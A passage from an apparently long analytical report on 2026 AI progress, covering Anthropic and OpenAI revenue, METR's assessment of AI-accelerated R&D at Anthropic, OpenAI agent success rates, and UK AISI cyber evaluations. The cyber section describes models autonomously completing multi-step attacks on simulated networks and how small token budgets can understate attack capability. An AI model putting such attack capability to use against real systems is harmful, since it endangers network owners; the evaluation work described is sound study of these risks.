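| End of September 2026 | Run rate about $50 billion (investor documents) | Run rate $71 billion (filing) |
| Latest | Run rate about $50 billion at the end of November (press report) | Run rate $81 billion at the end of October (filing) |

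Anthropic's revenue figures come from two Financial Express articles, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and, for the later quarters, *Anthropic revised S-1*. Anthropic's early run rates come from announcements by Anthropic (2025) and others that Willison (2026) collected, and the latest two from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and its November run rate from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

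The two columns are not directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this difference was behind the widely reported $70 billion run rate for OpenAI in September. Investors had asked for a number calculated Anthropic's way, and the press mistook it for the one OpenAI uses itself. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI was at about $70 billion at the end of September and Anthropic at about $71 billion, although the table seems to put Anthropic far ahead.

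### Other things that blur the figures

Revenue is price times quantity, and the price of a given capability has been falling. If the price falls to a fifth while use grows fivefold, revenue stays flat. When a seller doesn't have enough chips, it can raise its prices, and its revenue then grows faster than use.

Subsidies can make demand look stronger than it is. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about $2.10 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about $1.03. These totals include research and training, so they do not show that either company sells below the cost of running its models. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, so it probably isn't subsidizing its customers in general, though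 some subscriptions may still lose money.

Purchases among connected companies are harder to assess. Google bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering in November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud. This arrangement inflates Google's sales more than Anthropic's, which would be inflated only if Anthropic's investors were also large buyers of Claude. Outsiders can't check whether they are, because Anthropic doesn't name its biggest customers. Five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

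Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including AI developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers. Applied to nine months' revenue, that share would be about $2 billion.

### Faster progress or one company's growing weight

Todd added up the revenue of the frontier AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of about eightfold in early 2026. The combined growth rate can rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic speeds up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate moves towards tenfold as Anthropic's share of the total increases.

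If OpenAI's revenue started at $20 billion and grew 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic's started at $9 billion and grew tenfold a year, they would reach $70 billion and $90 billion after one year. Their combined revenue would be $160 billion, 5.5 times the starting total. After two years they would reach $245 billion and $900 billion, a further 7.2-fold increase in the total.

With these starting values, roughly those of December 2025, the combined rate at the start of 2026 would have been just under fivefold. This effect alone does not explain Todd's eightfold figure. Anthropic's own growth had also sped up, reaching an annualized 81-fold in the first three months of 2026 by Todd's calculation. He thought a shortage of compute would prevent the company from sustaining that pace.

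Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year once it had most of the market, or slow to OpenAI's pace. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and OpenAI's by nearly 50%. Their combined revenue grew at an annualized rate of just under fivefold, close to Todd's figure for 2025. On this evidence, the jump in early 2026 was at least partly a temporary surge at one company.

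The timing of each company's growth suggests that model quality affects revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized, and its run rate at the end of September was only $71 billion, so its sales seem to have grown slowly in the last weeks of the quarter. OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was $40 billion annualized, but its run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi attributes Anthropic's weak quarter partly to disappointing models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He expected growth to recover with Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September. Anthropic's run rate then rose by 14% in October, while OpenAI's was the same at the end of November as at the end of September. Customers can apparently switch within weeks. One company's revenue is therefore a good guide to how its models compare with its rivals', but the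 companies' combined revenue is a better indicator for AI as a whole.

### Tenfold revenue for every 15 index points

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, ties revenue to capability with a simple rule: revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. As a formula,

later revenue = earlier revenue × 10^(points gained / 15).

The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year, so the rule predicts that revenue will grow roughly tenfold each year. The next table compares this prediction with the run rates above.

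| Period | Points gained | Growth the rule predicts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 15 | 10 times | 3.3 times | 9 times | 4.1 times |
| January to September 2026 | about 11 | 5 to 6 times | 2.5 times | 7.9 times | 4.2 times |

The rule that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points fits Anthropic well and OpenAI badly. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold for about every 13 to 16 points, and OpenAI's for every 28 or 29. For the two companies combined, the figure was 24 points in 2025 and 18 in 2026. A further 30 points would multiply revenue a hundredfold under the rule, but only about elevenfold at OpenAI's rate.

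Even a close fit between the index and revenue would be weak evidence that capability drives revenue. Both rose throughout the period, but so did the number of salespeople, the number of finished products and customers' familiarity with AI. Data from two companies over less than three years aren't enough to separate these causes. Anthropic started from almost nothing, and small companies can grow tenfold in ways that large ones can't. Revenue also drives capability, because it pays for the compute that trains the next model. The rule may be good enough for a rough conversion over a year or so, with a wide margin of error, but revenue and the index aren't independent evidence if one has been calculated from the other.

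### Investment as a bet on future models

A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so companies that build one are betting on models that don't exist yet. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by the Financial Times's count, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans again.

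If all of this equipment lasted five years, it would cost $145 billion a year, before electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $121 billion in September. The comparison is rough, since buildings last longer than chips and some of the spending supports search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Still, the four companies evidently expect AI sales to keep growing fast.

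Capital spending is a good guide to how much compute developers will have in a year or two, but a much weaker guide to what that compute will achieve. The totals do not separate training from inference, and a company may spend because it fears falling behind rather than because it has seen strong results. Part of the increase in spending also reflects higher prices. Todd notes that the cost of renting an AI chip had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. He regards the rental price as an indicator in its own right. An H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could, by his estimate, run ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace an office worker who earns $50 an hour, buyers would bid the rent up much further. However, a shortage of new chips could produce the same rise.

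Contracts that a company cannot cancel are a stronger signal than plans, because backing out is expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of future spending, mostly on compute, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. That almost equals its revenue run rate at the time, so revenue has to keep growing to cover other costs. Muppidi and Hirsch point out that the contracts differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them. It can end a lease with SpaceX at 90 days' notice from 2027, while its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036.

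Share prices also reflect expectations about the future, but they change too quickly to be a good measure of capability. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances, with no matching drop in its models' capability (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, 2026). Anthropic's headline loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is just as misleading, because about $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. The charge arose because the company had become more valuable, which raised the value of debt that lenders could convert into shares.

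### Why revenue can soar while adoption creeps

In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, an increase of about a fifth. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew fivefold between December and May. These growth rates can differ so much because the survey counts each firm once, regardless of how much it spends on AI.

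Total spending on AI equals the number of firms that use it times the average amount each one spends, so if the number of firms rises by 22% and total spending grows fivefold, the average firm must be spending about four times as much. Anthropic's filing shows this kind of growth in spending per customer. Its net revenue retention, which measures how existing customers' spending changes over a year, was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue grew about thirteenfold over twelve months, so existing customers account for roughly two-thirds of the increase, if the measure covers all of them.

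Spending is also highly concentrated. Sacra, a company that collects data on private firms, reports that the 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September. They paid an average of $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 for each of the roughly 40 million other customers. Even if all 11,900 were American firms, they would make up about 0.2% of US businesses with employees, so their spending could double without visibly changing the Census figure.

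Heavy spending by a few thousand firms is better evidence of what the best models can do than light use by millions, since a company seldom pays millions of dollars a year for a tool that doesn't work. The Census figure is a better measure of how far AI has changed the economy, and it indicates that most firms had not started using AI.

Profits have changed even less than adoption. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. That share stayed flat partly because of how the question was asked, since a company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 10% counts as a "yes" both times. Competition can also lead firms to pass savings on to customers through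 lower prices, so AI can make an industry more productive without making its firms more profitable. AI companies' revenue is also a cost to their customers, which lowers those customers' profits until the tools save or earn more than they cost.

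## AI research done by AI inside the companies that build it

The companies that build AI are among its heaviest users, and much of that use is for developing their next models. If AI speeds up this research, better models arrive sooner and can speed up work on their successors. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), although some reserve the term for AI that creates its successors without human help.

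### Why the loop could break past trends

Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a new generation of models, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The next three generations then take 8 months, 5.3 months and 3.6 months. A forecaster who extended the original pace would expect these three generations to take three years, but they would arrive within 17 months. The trends in time horizons and index scores come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, so extending them assumes that research continues at roughly that speed. The example leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last, which could slow or stop this feedback loop.

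### From more code to faster progress

Code counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are also the easiest to misread because they don't directly measure researcher uplift or AI R&D acceleration. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's useful output, including work that may involve no code, such as planning and interpreting experiments. AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI raises the pace of progress in AI itself, and it also depends on how much compute is available for experiments.

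Anthropic reported that its contributors merged an average of eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated what this implies for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that AI helps only with code. In the simplest version of his model,

research output = (code output)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

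If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. The table shows the results of Kwa's model for three values of the elasticity of substitution, where a higher value means that code substitutes more easily for other work.

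| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers move the time they save into that other work, so their code can have grown eightfold only if AI made coding far faster. The speedup could be smaller if code is a good substitute, because researchers would then code nearly all day, and the extra hours of coding would explain part of the growth.

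The model's main weakness is that it assumes a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first productivity trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise in output by 1.8 lowers the uplift to about 2.1. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that the increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift about 1.6. Kwa replies that output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026, even though AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period and newer models were not much wordier. His central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and he stresses that others at METR disagree.

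Even an uplift of 2.5 would not make progress 2.5 times as fast, because experiments need compute as well as people. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.6 makes it only 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. Eight times as much code is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress. The exponents are rough guesses, so these figures are better evidence of how large the gap between code output and progress can be than of where Anthropic stood.

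### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, the public had to rely on the companies' own accounts of how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests had shown the model's limits.

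Anthropic then gave METR far more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, followed 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which includes scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

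METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish.

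According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the estimate depends partly on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. In the document it published with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 without the newest models. METR also repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that almost every version gave a factor of about two.

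METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this share very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would have multiplied that pace by about 1.6. Under Greenblatt's formula with fixed compute, that 1.6-fold speedup would require a researcher uplift of about 2.4, close to Kwa's estimate.

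Anthropic's employees reported a much bigger effect, estimating in informal Slack polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

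People may also be answering the wrong question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI, because speed and value can differ when AI changes which tasks people do. If a researcher uses AI to build in one hour a chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand, the speed-up is 20-fold. But if the researcher would never have spent more than two hours on the chart, the gain in value is at most twofold. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold uplift across all work would make progress almost four times as fast. This is above the top of METR's range for Anthropic, so the polls probably overstate the uplift a great deal.

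METR also heard that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic's own automation figures are consistent with this. Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August, though people still supervised it. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the share does not measure how important the work was.

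### Faster growth in inputs as an alternative cause

METR had Anthropic's figures for many kinds of training and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute had been growing for years, and that growth had already contributed to the old trend, so compute could explain a steeper trend only if it had begun to grow faster. The public cannot repeat METR's check without the same figures.

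METR's conclusion covers training compute but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them proportionally more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. Under Greenblatt's formula, if research labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

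This is a model of what Anthropic had reason to do, so figures for what the company did would make it more convincing. It also depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was still indirectly responsible. The difference matters for a forecast because compute costs money and takes time to build, whereas a company can give all its staff a better model at once.

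According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. Their finding does not contradict METR's claim about training compute, since a company can increase its staff, experiments and spending on agents without changing how fast its training runs grow. Rodriguez reports that METR also considered other explanations, such as hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and thought that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

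Another objection, from Toby Ord, is that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which may have produced a one-off jump. Suppose the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, of which 5 came from a single jump. The remaining 14 points would be only 1.4 times the old rate. Ord also gets a factor of 1.4 for Anthropic's progress after allowing for Mythos. Such a jump can occur even if compute grew no faster over the long run, because compute increases in large steps and a one-year window may contain one. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

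Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. Its acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the field since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster, far from a doubling. If AI alone had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect a larger acceleration at OpenAI, which has comparable models and uses them heavily. However, OpenAI also paused some of its training for safety reasons in the summer.

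Anthropic has probably seen a real acceleration on tasks with checkable answers, though Ord's 1.4 is still plausible. The evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is weaker. METR adds that it may be underestimating the acceleration if automation continues to spread, and that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. It may be overestimating the acceleration if harder-to-check work has sped up less.

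### The redacted evidence and Anthropic's threshold

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

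Readers can therefore see the trend in the index but not most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge METR's finding that shortages of compute, data or new ideas are unlikely to block progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

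Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would speed up rivals and increase the risks that worry METR. That concern is reasonable for specific training methods, but it is a weaker reason to hide coarse figures, such as how fast total R&D compute has grown, which would help outsiders assess Tadepalli's argument.

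METR takes donations and refuses payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had some reason to be sceptical of its result, since it had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research normally brings diminishing returns. Outsiders can test part of the conclusion. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli checked the doubling against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

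The size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at two years of progress in one, and plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. Its August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In September, the document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5, according to Zvi. But METR got 1.97 from the private figures behind the August report, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

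Anthropic later stated in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected of its next models. It was still evaluating the implications. A threshold of exactly 2 is difficult to use when the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, because the company could be above or below it for months and no one could show which. Starting the safeguards at a lower estimate, such as 1.5, would allow for some error and for the time needed to build them.

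### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI has published less about the pace of its progress but more about what its agents do. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at real requests from researchers, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

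A November update under the same title gave success rates for agents working on their own. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by type of work.

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
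| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives completion rates for broader groups of tasks between August and October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents seem to do best at reporting on existing work and worst at building something that has to fit into a large system. Such building is closer to what a company needs to automate for AI to develop its own successors.

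OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of requests and serving code makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the model. But OpenAI's September study also found that researchers delegated longer and more demanding tasks as the year went on. If tasks within the two-to-four-hour range also became harder, the true improvement was larger than the measured rise. OpenAI could settle this by testing its newest agents on a fixed sample of the tasks from March.

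OpenAI's researchers are using agents more. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's use was worth over $600 a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The October rate comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, although running the models probably costs OpenAI less than it charges. At the 90th percentile, use reached $23,000 a day. Researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

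These figures measure how much work goes into research. An agent that runs all night adds the same amount to the total whether it succeeds or fails. OpenAI also found that experiments per researcher had increased, reaching a record in August, but it notes that its compute had grown a lot too.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, each remaining person does the work of about 1.7 people (1 / 0.6). This estimate is far below the 12-fold uplift in Anthropic's polls. The question was hypothetical, and one company's staff may not resemble another's, but asking people what they would give up probably makes them think harder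 than asking them for a multiplier.

### Minutes on real tasks and hours on benchmarks

Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. If the horizons doubled with every 5 index points, they would be 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly 9 hours and 6 hours. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from such extrapolations.

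Naam's OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous, impossible or spoiled by faulty tools, and he thinks the uncertainty in this adjustment changes little. The two success rates OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough test of the adjustment's size. The table uses METR's logistic curve, fitted through these rates with the tasks treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. It then excludes a fixed share of tasks, which are assumed to fail however short they are.

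| Tasks that always fail | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 1.0 hours | 3.0 hours | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

The unadjusted 80% horizon for October happens to equal Naam's adjusted figure, but two points far from the 80% level cannot confirm it. The table shows that if 20% of tasks always fail, the 80% horizon rises to 44 minutes and the gap from the benchmark extrapolation shrinks from 33-fold to 12-fold. Naam is therefore right that the gap remains after a generous adjustment.

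His claim about growth is less secure. Without an adjustment for tasks that always fail, the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. If 10% of tasks always fail, it doubles in about 9 months, and if 20% do, in about 6. The 50% horizon doubles every four to five months in all three cases, close to METR's benchmark trend. A constant share of such tasks hardly affects the growth of the 50% horizon, but it holds down the 80% horizon more and more as agents improve. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large that share is. Even the easiest type of task in OpenAI's table had a success rate of only 79%, though agent errors may have caused many of those failures.

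The two sets of hours also mean different things. OpenAI's classifier estimated how long a person would need to do work inside the company, whereas METR's times come from engineers who were seldom specialists in the task. If specialists are ten times faster, that alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show whether its gap is growing.

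The comparison also depends on which tasks researchers delegate, and these are rarely a random sample of their work. They may keep easy tasks that take less time to do than to explain, or ask an agent to try something hard because little is lost if it fails. Both habits lower the success rate without making the model any weaker. Researchers may also avoid giving agents work that they expect to go badly, which raises the rate. Benchmark tasks stay the same when these habits change, but they leave out the vague instructions and unfamiliar internal tools that are part of the job.

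Naam's comparison is good evidence that an AI with a nine-hour benchmark horizon can't necessarily take over nine hours of a researcher's work. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving. An agent that fails half the time can still speed up research if the researcher can spot the failures quickly, because trying again takes little effort. But if errors go unnoticed, even an agent that succeeds 80% of the time could be unsafe to leave alone.

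### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research for a while without starting a loop that keeps accelerating. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR take up this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which introduces a model of whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself. The basic condition is a race between better tools and harder problems. If each generation of models makes research u times as fast, and the next improvement takes d times as much research, the time between generations changes by a factor of

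d / u.

In the earlier example, u was 1.5 and d was 1, so development time shrank by a third with every generation. If d is also 1.5, each generation takes 12 months and the loop only keeps progress steady. If d is 1.8, the intervals lengthen to 14 months and then 17, even though AI keeps making researchers faster.

Compute also affects whether the loop speeds up or slows down. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour with fixed compute multiplies the pace by 1.46, but doubling both doubles the pace. With d at 1.5, the loop would slow down slightly in the first case and accelerate in the second. Tadepalli therefore thinks his argument favours rules that restrict R&D compute. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but the small gains from extra spending in its NanoGPT experiment suggest that agents can run out of good ideas when they work alone.

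Coming up with ideas may be the last part of research that people hand over to AI. Researchers at OpenAI credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pre-training staff said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who work on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a small group, and people may overlook AI help that came in small pieces.

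OpenAI's researchers also thought they were still better than its AI agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, but one had no confidence that this would last. In the company's usage data through August, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, while nearly every other kind of research work had grown. A sharp rise in planning, with researchers acting on the plans, would be earlier evidence of a self-sustaining loop than another increase in code.

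## Tests of dangerous capabilities in cyber security and biology

Evaluators test whether new models could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, because governments want to know before anyone tries. A high score doesn't mean harm will follow, since an attacker must also get past the model's safeguards and the victim's defences. In cyber security, the tests of 2026 gave early warning of rapid progress, though the testers underestimated its speed. In biology, models did well on written tests, but the largest laboratory trial found that using them had no clear effect on what beginners could do.

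### Two measures of cyber ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, measures cyber ability in two ways. The first is a time horizon like METR's, but for security tasks and at 80% reliability. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

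AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that its estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. This raises the estimated growth from about 2.8 times a year to almost six times. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. At the February rate, that horizon would have grown to only about 40 minutes by April 2026, but Mythos Preview solved all six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to estimate a horizon reliably, and the longest takes an expert only 12 hours. AISI could not tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster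 trend or a one-off jump.

AISI's second measure uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack in many connected steps. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

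The average number of steps completed shows progress earlier than the number of complete attacks does. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 never completed an attack, so a count of complete attacks would have shown no progress before Mythos Preview.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, an improvement that could be due to chance. It also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. Neither range had active defenders, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

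### What a low token budget hides

AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the resulting horizons understate what the models could do for an attacker who paid for more tokens.

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, repeated some of their tests with far larger token budgets to see how much a low limit hides agents' abilities. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on AISI's ranges,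 with no plateau at the budgets tested.

AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A developer that tested only at the smaller token budget could wrongly conclude that the model was safely below a danger threshold. A single run with a large token budget cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, but running 100 tasks ten times each at the average price costs $10,000 per model.

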